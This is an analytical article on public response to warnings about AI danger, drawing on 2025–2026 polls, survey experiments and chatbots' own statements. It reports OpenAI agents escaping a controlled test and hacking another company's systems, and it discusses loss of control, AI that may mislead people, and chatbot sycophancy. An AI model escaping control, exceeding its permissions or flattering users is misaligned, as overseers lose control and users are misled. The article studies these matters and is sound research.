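# Public response to warnings about AI danger, including warnings voiced by AI systems

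## What a warning about AI is, and what it means to heed one

Computer scientists, politicians and the heads of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it is dangerous. Lately, some warnings have also come from chatbots, which often answer yes when asked whether AI threatens people. Would anyone act on a public warning from an AI system?

Most of the evidence on this question is indirect. It comes from opinion polls about AI, experiments with human speakers, and studies of machine-written messages about health, politics or false news. Before using it, we need to establish what counts as acting on a warning and who the audience thinks is speaking.

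### Five steps

Sociologists who study floods and industrial accidents treat the response to a warning as a series of stages. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000), a review written with nuclear power plants in mind, lists six: people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, apply it to themselves, decide what to do, and do it. The list for AI is slightly different. People heed a warning about AI to the extent that they move through five steps: they notice it, believe it, worry, support a policy, and act. Support for a policy replaces the private decision to evacuate because hardly anyone can protect themselves from AI alone. Acting includes writing to a representative, changing one's vote or, for an official, making a rule.

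Ruth, an invented listener, is driving a delivery van when her radio plays a clip of an AI system saying that machines like it could escape human control. If she misses the clip because she is changing lanes, the warning has failed. If she hears it, she may decide that the system says whatever its makers want, and not believe it. Or she may believe it but think that, like asteroid strikes, it has no bearing on her daily life. If it does worry her, she may worry about self-driving vans, and support a policy that protects drivers' jobs but does nothing about the control of AI. She may even come to favour limits on AI development and tell a pollster so, but base her vote in the next election on hospital waiting lists. A researcher who measured belief would then count the warning as a success, while one who counted letters to Parliament would count it as a failure.

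People don't always go through these steps in order. Someone can support AI regulation without worrying about AI, because rules for big companies sound sensible, so support for a policy does not show that a warning produced it. People also pause along the way to ask others about the warning. Disaster researchers call this milling, and according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), it happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. If that holds for AI, a machine's warning would never work on its own. Ruth, for example, would ask her brother and want to know whether anybody with a reputation to lose agreed.

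It is uncertain whether findings from disaster research hold for AI warnings, because that research deals with dangers that occur at a particular place and time. Mileti and Peek say every warning should cover the hazard, location, time, recommended action and source. A warning that AI may one day escape control can name a source and, loosely, a hazard, but it seldom includes a date or a recommended action. According to Mileti and Peek, such vagueness leaves people to define the danger for themselves, and even a plain figure does not prevent this, because some people interpret a 50% probability as near certainty and others as rather unlikely.

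People can also heed a warning too much. Mileti and Peek report that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

### What the warnings are about

Some warnings concern harms already happening, such as lost jobs or biased loan decisions. Others concern misuse, where criminals or governments use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Still others concern loss of control, where AI systems act outside their instructions and people cannot stop them, and some concern human extinction.

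Experts may list different AI risks than the public would. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 specialists helped prepare, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all covered in the 2025 edition, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

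Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The term refers to the severity of the outcome, whatever its cause. Misuse of AI could cause such an outcome if someone used it to design a sufficiently bad pandemic. Losing control of an AI system usually would not, since a program can exceed its instructions on one company's network without hurting anyone. Public warnings tend not to distinguish between existential risk, misuse and loss of control. This was true of the September 2026 warnings, which Veiga (2026) summarised for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

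This makes answers about "worry" hard to interpret. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks of AI chatbots and 77% that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits, so at least 47% agreed with both. The statement about worry did not specify any risk, so someone worried about losing her job and someone worried about extinction could have given the same answer.

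### Who is speaking

A person may sign a text that an AI wrote, such as a newspaper column or a letter to a senator, and readers then judge the person. A publisher may instead attach a source label, which tells the audience who or what produced a message, for example "AI-generated". Readers of a text with that label know that a machine wrote it, but the text may be about something other than AI, such as tax or vaccines. An AI system may also speak in its own voice about AI, including itself, as Anthropic's chatbot Claude did when US senator Bernie Sanders interviewed it.

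People often confuse these situations, but we can tell them apart by asking who the messenger is, meaning the person, organization or machine that the audience believes is speaking. A machine-voiced warning is a warning about AI danger that the audience believes comes from an AI system. A labelled warning and an AI speaking about AI both qualify. The signed column does not, even if it persuades many readers, because its success would be evidence that machines can write good arguments, not that people would listen to a machine.

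*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that varied a text's real author and its apparent source separately. The researchers gave 606 people short reference texts on subjects such as Canada and the Academy Awards. Half the texts came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT, and the researchers presented them as a ChatGPT reply, a Wikipedia page or plain text. Neither the presentation nor the real author made a detectable difference to how credible readers found the texts, although they rated ChatGPT's as clearer and more engaging. Little of this carries over to warnings, because the chatbot dates from March 2023 and people can accept a reference text on a subject like Canada without much trust in its source.

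### Why an AI is an odd messenger

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy the audience judges the messenger to be. Huschens and colleagues trace the two parts to work by Hovland and others in the early 1950s, which found that people judged the same content more or less credible depending on who they thought had produced it. Expertise is the perceived ability to make valid statements on the subject, and trustworthiness is the perceived willingness to make them. Because both are perceptions, a confident person who knows little about the subject can still seem credible.

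A chatbot has no reliable view of its own workings, and it learned to talk about AI largely from what people had written, including many warnings. It therefore lacks the inside knowledge that a listener might expect it to have because it is itself an AI. In October 2026, a journalist put the title question of Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’* to the chatbot. Claude answered yes, "in principle", and added that it could not fully verify its own inner workings and that people should not take its word for it.

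People do have some trust in chatbots on ordinary subjects. In the survey by Enock and Margetts, between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted chatbots' information at least somewhat on health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services. They trusted experts, search engines and friends and family more on most topics, and newspapers, television and social media less. These figures probably overstate the public's trust, because about 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, whereas a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, cited by Enock and Margetts, put the share of the British public at 58%. The survey also did not include AI among its topics, and trusting an answer one looked for is quite different from trusting an unsolicited warning.

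An AI that warns about AI seems to speak against its own interest, which usually makes people trust a speaker more, but it is unclear whether a chatbot has such an interest. Its maker clearly has several. When Gulf News put its question to Claude, Anthropic had just warned of catastrophic risk in the papers for its stock market listing, and Claude told the journalist that it was not a neutral party. A suspicious reader could take such a warning as legal caution, or as advertising that the product is powerful enough to fear.

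What a chatbot says about AI danger also depends on what it is asked. In Mint's *Does AI think it is a danger to humans?*, the columnist Mala Bhargava describes asking six chatbots whether AI poses a threat to humans. All six said yes, with varying qualifications, while the US government's web assistant declined to give an opinion. For Tom's Guide's *I had ChatGPT explain the 7 main arguments AI doomers make*, a writer asked ChatGPT, one of Bhargava's six, to challenge the case for alarm. ChatGPT objected, for instance, that superior intelligence does not automatically bring unlimited power. This looks like sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user and give the answer the question invites. But two journalists' exercises cannot establish that, and a human expert who fears AI could also list the objections if asked. Still, someone who sees only the chatbot's answer cannot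 tell how much the question shaped it.

An AI system that warns about AI also faces a difficulty that no human messenger has. If the warning is true, the system belongs to a class of machines that may mislead people, which is a reason to discount what it says. But listeners who trust it completely have less reason to fear it. They can resolve this by trusting today's system to speak honestly about more capable future ones, but they have to draw that distinction themselves.

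### What each kind of study can establish

Suppose an AI system's warning airs on national television, and two days later a poll finds that 60% of adults are worried about AI. If the sample is sound, a poll like this shows how many people hold a view at one time, but it does not show why they hold it. All 60% may have been worried before the warning aired.

If the firm had asked the same question the week before and found 55%, it would have a before-and-after survey showing a rise of five percentage points. The rise is evidence that opinion changed, but only weak evidence that the broadcast caused the change, because other things happened in the meantime. For example, a large employer might have announced on the Wednesday that it was replacing its call centres with AI.

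A survey experiment deals with the rival causes by randomly assigning respondents to see either the warning or something else. The two groups then differ beforehand only by chance, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the message. With 1,000 people in each group and about 60% of them worried, chance alone can produce gaps of up to about four points. Careful researchers also preregister the study, fixing its hypotheses and analysis in public before they collect the data, so that they cannot pick out a favorable result afterwards. The design is weak on the first and last of the five steps, because the experimenter shows the warning to people who might never have noticed it at home, and usually records their answers a few minutes later, before they have had a chance to act.

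A case report covers a single event, such as the Sanders interview or Bhargava's afternoon with six chatbots. It can prove that something is possible and describe in detail how it happened. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened otherwise or how often it would happen again.

The effect of a warning on a person's worry is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is the worry the person would report after hearing the warning and *Y*(0) is the worry the same person would report without it. Nobody can observe both, so an experiment compares the average of *Y*(1) in one random group with the average of *Y*(0) in another. Pollsters can instead ask people directly whether a warning made them more concerned. This is simpler, but respondents must guess *Y*(0) and report whether the difference is positive or negative.

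Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often take the easier course of reporting the level of their attitude, *Y*(1), instead of the change. In one of their tests, respondents read that a colleague had accused a Republican state legislator of sexual harassment, which he denied. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans (57%) said it made no difference. But in the randomised comparison, support among Democrats barely changed (0.02 points on a seven-point scale), while support among Republicans fell by 2.01 points. The Democrats would not have voted for him anyway, and they used the question to express that opposition.

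Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the direct question gave the opposite direction of effect from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. A later correction notice, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, does not change that count. The exact count deserves little weight, because some of the experimental effects were close to zero, where the sign means little, and some of the groups were small. But the direct question did no better than chance at finding the direction of an effect, so it can't be used to judge the effect's size.

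Concern about a danger seems to behave like support for a politician. SurveyMonkey's *how to ask about attitude change* describes the company's own test with a new COVID variant. When it asked people directly how the variant had changed their concern, 39% said they were more concerned. Only 17% were more concerned when it used the format that Graham and Coppock recommend, in which people state their present view and then estimate what it would have been had they not known the news. That estimate is also a guess and can be wrong. A pollster who asked whether Claude's warning had made people more concerned about AI would likewise get a yes from many who were already worried.

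## Opinion polls before and after the warnings of 2026

In one week of September 2026, several people who build AI told the American public that it might kill everyone. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI before and after that week, so their results give a rough idea of how prominent human warnings affect opinion. None of these warnings came from an AI system, but one that did would address the same public, most of whom already said they were worried.

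### What Americans heard

The September dates below come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay on why so few people act on their fears. The account of the summer's incident comes from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

- Summer: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems.
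- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".
- 9 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately pace the growth of AI's abilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, and so did Elon Musk.

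The OpenAI incident was a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might lead people to take the risk seriously. The warnings that followed in September were mostly insiders' opinions. Americans also heard the opposite opinion from President Trump, who said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction.

Ipsos polled 1,277 adults for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September, and 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The true share is probably lower, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news. Even so, a large part of the public seems to have noticed the warnings, which is the first of the five steps.

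### How worried people said they were

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, recorded the highest figure for fear of extinction, at 73% of adults. In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, though that wording committed respondents to very little.

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said this was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

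SmarterArticles takes the Politico figures as a sign that belief rose after the warnings. The only earlier figure it gives for the same belief comes from October 2025, when YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. We can't compare that directly with Politico's 63%, because the questions differ. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% might well call that a significant risk but wouldn't call extinction likely. That person, and quite possibly Hubinger, would count as worried only in the Politico poll. The difference in wording could account for the whole ten-point gap.

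The public also worried more about people misusing AI than about the AI itself, the danger that the insiders Coxon and Hubinger had warned of. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about misuse by people.

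Chapman University in California asks Americans every year what they are afraid of, and its 2026 results, published in October, included two fears about AI in the top ten. Popular Science reports that 51.9% were afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third, and 49.7% were afraid of AI hurting the economy. These results can't be a response to the warnings, because the university surveyed its 1,221 adults between 7 and 21 April, according to *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article by the Greek outlet Gazzetta. They also don't show a rise in fear of AI, because Chapman had never asked about it before. Popular Science notes that, with a margin of error of 3.79 points, the order of the third to tenth places is uncertain.

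The AI fears that ranked highly in Chapman's survey were fairly practical. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* mentions that fears of AI hurting the environment, replacing people at work and damaging personal relationships ranked further down the top 25.

In other polls, negative views of AI already outnumbered positive ones before September. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% of them thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite, and that 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% favourably. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. 39% expected it to be negative, 18% expected it to be positive, and 35% expected the good and the bad to be about equal.

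The polling firm Russian Field conducted a later online survey of 1,800 adults in Russia between 3 and 6 November. It asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were "rather justified or rather exaggerated". The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that over 60% called the fears justified, but its own breakdown adds up to 59%, with 18% saying definitely justified and 41% rather justified. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since two figures that round to 18 and 41 always add up to less than 60. Another 31% thought the fears were exaggerated.

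The Russian figures rise with age, from 49% among people under 30 to 68% among those over 60. In the United States, however, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. The two questions differ, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between Russians and Americans. Still, it is a reason not to assume that young people everywhere are more relaxed about AI, or more alarmed, than older people.

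### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Support for slowing AI down depends heavily on the other answers a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Public First's poll for Politico offered a simpler choice, and 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Reuters/Ipsos asked only whether slowing down would be good or bad, and 55% said good, 13% said bad and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

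Someone who wanted a modest slowdown could have answered all three polls consistently and been counted in the 47%, the 55% and the 48%, the last because that poll offered no milder option. "Half of Americans want a pause" is therefore too strong a summary. The CBS News headline for its own poll, which said Americans want to slow development but not stop it, was more accurate.

Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that both Trump and Harris voters favoured a pause in the Politico poll, by 44% to 40% among those who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and by 58% to 28% among those who had voted for Kamala Harris.

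Some pollsters mentioned a trade-off. Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. These are better questions than ones without a trade-off, although any sacrifice would be made by companies or the nation, not by respondents personally.

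Americans gave much the same answers before the warnings. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll from May 2025 in which 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The December result is at least as cautious as the 73% to 23% split that Reuters/Ipsos found on a similar question after the September warnings.

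Pollsters have also asked, in slightly different words, whether AI is moving too fast. Six in ten voters thought so in a Fox News poll that Bevan described in early February in *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026). In mid-May, 71% of Americans thought so in an Economist/YouGov poll (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and about two weeks later YouGov (2026) put the figure at 65%. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". These polls don't suggest that the September warnings convinced many people that AI was moving too fast, since the October figure is only one point below YouGov's last reading, and YouGov's two May readings differ by six points.

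### Questions asked more than once

Comparisons are safer when the same pollster asks the same question. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists its results from April 2025 and March 2026 side by side. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) gives the latest result, from 3,488 adults in June. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) has Australian figures, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers the question closest to what Coxon and Hubinger said.

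| Pollster | Answer | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| Pew, in Tangermann | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 52% (June 2026) |
| Bentley-Gallup, in Semafor | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026) |
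| Lowy Institute (Australia) | Risks outweigh benefits | 52% (2024), 64% (2026) |
| YouGov, liberals | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023), 61% (2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023), 44% (2026) |

Opinion has clearly turned against AI over a year or more. But only two pollsters in the table, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos, asked their question both earlier in 2026 and soon after the September warnings. Quinnipiac recorded a fall of two points, and Reuters/Ipsos recorded a rise of three.

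Neither change is large enough to distinguish from chance. If two polls have margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin for the difference between them is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²), which is larger than either. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Quinnipiac's March telephone poll of 1,397 people had a margin of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). If the September margin was similar, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three.

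The Straits Times notes that 39% was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. This only slightly strengthens the case for a real rise. If the pollsters had asked once a month and opinion had not changed, the latest of the seven readings would still have a one in seven chance of being the highest.

So these polls rule out a large jump on these two questions, but not a small one. They also measure the warnings' effect only indirectly. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and a person can come to believe that AI may kill everyone in ten years while still expecting it to help with everyday tasks in the meantime. Quinnipiac's new question on human survival would have been a better test, but there is no March result to compare it with.

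YouGov disagrees that little has changed. Its report on an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and a report on British opinion from the same month is titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. YouGov's view and the finding of little change may well both be right. If YouGov asked about the seriousness of the risks, it may have detected a change that Quinnipiac missed by asking about daily life. "Rising quickly" is also a fair description of the past year, whether or not concern rose further in September.

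The best documented rise in concern about AI came before the warnings. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, far more than chance would produce. The share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four, so more of the increase seems to have come from the undecided than from optimists. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose even faster, from 56% to 70%. The Bentley-Gallup survey recorded a similar turn, sharpest among young adults, after what Gallup (2026) calls two years of improving attitudes. The warnings from Coxon and Hubinger came too late to explain why opinion worsened in 2025, which may have been mostly because of worries about work.

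### Why opinion may have moved so little

Perhaps most people had already made up their minds. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67% agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. People who already held these views would have heard the September warnings as confirmation. If so, warnings from AI systems would have limited value, because they would mostly tell people what they already think. But some opinions could still have shifted. Almost half of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival were only "somewhat" concerned, and a highly effective warning could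 have made them very concerned.

Another explanation is that agreeing with a pollster that AI might destroy humanity takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. The 17% who told Public First that destruction was almost certain probably do not all live as though they expect it. Some of them may have been expressing dislike of AI companies, like the Democrats in Graham and Coppock's experiment whose answers expressed dislike of a Republican. Blaze Media reports that the figure was 17% among both Trump voters and Harris voters, so any such dislike did not follow party lines. If agreeing is this easy, the share of people who agree may be high both before and after a warning, whatever they believe.

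Polls also suggest that people worry more about AI's effect on jobs in general than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of people with jobs were very or somewhat concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked about the whole household, about half of the 4,531 adults surveyed feared that AI could put someone in it out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Extinction may also feel like something that happens to humanity in general, even though it would by definition include the respondent.

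The warnings may also have got people's attention without changing their beliefs, which would fit the 69% who said they had followed the news. Greater attention would show up in how important people think AI is compared with other problems, but there is little evidence on that. SmarterArticles cites Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, in which healthcare ranked first, with 61% worrying about it a great deal, and AI was not among the 16 categories. Because respondents could not choose AI, its absence is not evidence for the essay's conclusion that people don't volunteer AI as a concern. The survey also took place six months before the September warnings, so it could not show their effect. A better test would ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, before and after the warnings. Chapman's ranking is more informative than Gallup's because it included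 AI, and fears about AI came close behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and a new world war (58%), but it dates from April and so also predates the September warnings.

Finally, the national average may hide a widening gap between political groups. In the clearest example, YouGov's series on AI ending humanity, concern rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but held steady among conservatives, who had been slightly more worried at the start. Something similar may have happened during 2026 with opinion on the speed of AI development. At the turn of May and June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans. The overall totals in the two polls were almost identical, at 65% and 64%.

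The warnings may have persuaded Democrats while Trump's dismissals reassured Republicans, but the evidence for this comes from two pollsters with different samples and slightly different questions, and most of the divergence in YouGov's own series could have come well before September. If people do take their view of AI danger from their party, they will want to know what their party thinks of an AI system before they decide whether to believe its warning.

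These explanations all fit a high, nearly flat line, and more than one can be true. A pollster who questioned the same people before and after a warning could begin to distinguish between the explanations by checking whether the people who changed their answers had been undecided, had been "somewhat concerned" or belonged to one party. Polls that question different people each time show only the net change, however large their samples.

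### Worried, and still using chatbots

More Americans use AI every year, and more say it does harm. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who never use it fell from 33% to 27%. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents in the same March survey were very or somewhat concerned about AI, so many of the concerned must have been users. In the Yahoo News survey in which 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of chatbot users called chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

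Continued chatbot use is poor evidence that people are insincere when they say they fear AI could threaten humanity, though SmarterArticles treats the combination as a puzzle. A user who gave up chatbots would lose something every day without noticeably reducing the risk, just as one passenger who refuses to fly has no noticeable effect on the climate. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who told the AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving lorries, made the same point: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

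Political action would be a better measure, since it is the only kind of action that could help, but the signs of it are weak. SmarterArticles mentions a march in London on 28 February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. About 300 people came. The march took place in another country more than six months before the September warnings, so it is not evidence of how people responded to them, but it does show how small the movement was when they were issued. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of what the magazine calls a small group of people with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

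Data centres have drawn more opposition. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% opposed building one in their community, and of them about 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. By October, the AP was reporting that data centres were prominent in major political races. So Americans do act politically on worries about AI when it affects their neighbourhood and raises their bills. Voters have no equally easy target when the warning is about losing control of AI, whether it comes from a person or an AI system.

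Worry about AI is related to how often people use it. In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Using AI may make people less afraid, or less fearful people may be more willing to try it, and the survey doesn't show which. Either way, a chatbot that warned its users would be reaching the less frightened part of the public.

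## Experiments on what an AI risk message says

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events at the time, which the September polls could not do. Several teams have tested messages about AI danger in experiments, and others have used a weaker design, asking the same people the same questions before and after they saw a message. Most of the messages made people rate AI as more dangerous a few minutes later. There is less evidence that the messages made people want a particular policy, and none that they made anybody act.

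### What a warning does to belief

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, harms it already causes (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to make them sound alike. Participants saw them as news, so they were not warnings voiced by an AI, even though ChatGPT had worded them.

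Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up a point. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would appear true by chance even if all of them were false.

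The headlines changed people's beliefs about what AI is capable of. This is a fairly weak sort of belief, since someone can think AI capable of killing everyone and still not expect it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after their first experiment, and by the third they were asking separately whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was and what its impact would be. People still rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, even just after reading about extinction.

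In May 2024, another team tested longer messages in a survey of 3,165 American adults. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI in areas such as health care, education and public safety. Others read a matching article on the benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The article on dangers made people rate AI's likely impact on their lives 0.80 points more negatively on a seven-point scale, while the one on benefits made them rate it 0.40 points more positively.

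Very short messages seem to have less effect. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could spell the end of humanity. Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read it. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The radio clip that Ruth hears in her van is closer in length to that sentence than to a 400-word article.

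The article also had an advantage that the clip would not, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on it. The result therefore describes people who read the article, while many newspaper readers would have skimmed it. The control group had no article to skim, so the people left in the other groups may have been more patient on average, which weakens the comparison.

A message's tone also affects how much people believe it. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups read articles saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as the control. The frightening article raised estimates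 of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found the frightening article less credible, which weakened the effect. An AI system that tried to frighten people would face the same trade-off, and people may find it less credible to begin with.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

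Some critics of extinction warnings say that they draw attention away from the harms AI does now, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test that claim. In the first, the extinction headlines also slightly raised the rating for present harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In the second, they lowered the rating of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed significance after correction. The third found no significant effect. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

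But critics also worry that attention is limited, and a rating scale doesn't force people to divide it. Respondents can rate extinction, bias and job losses all highly, while an editor with one front page or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some people to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the main text of their article does not report the rankings. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms, but they provide little evidence about whether editors and politicians can attend to both.

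### Counting converts

Campaigners have reported much larger effects than academics, mostly because of how they measure them. *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each by Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to make the public aware of existential risks. The American and Dutch participants listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about AI, and then made the list again. The researchers counted a person's awareness as raised if AI appeared only on the second list, or if it ranked higher there than on the first.

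Suppose a participant named Ruth writes "nuclear war, climate change, pandemic", watches a CNN clip in which Stephen Hawking warns that AI could end the human race, and then replaces the pandemic with AI on the second list. The researchers count her as a success whether she found Hawking convincing, thought the clip was silly but guessed what the researchers wanted, or named AI because it was the last thing she had heard about.

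By this count, an average of 40% of participants became more aware, with results ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Part of that spread is chance. If every item had worked on 40% of people, a survey of 50 would usually give a result within 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 14 percentage points, of that figure. That range includes the lowest result, 26%, but not the highest, 64%, so at least one item probably worked better than the rest. Videos also did better than articles. In April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and got results from about 30% to 52%, which could differ by chance alone. The group thinks the results differed because of trust in the news outlet, which concerns the messenger rather than what the message says.

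None of these surveys had a control group. A group that watched a video about AI with nothing alarming in it would have been a better control than one that watched a cookery video, since few cookery viewers would have had any reason to add AI to their lists. If 25% of the group that watched the AI video had then listed AI, the warnings could account for only the other 15 points of the 40% average.

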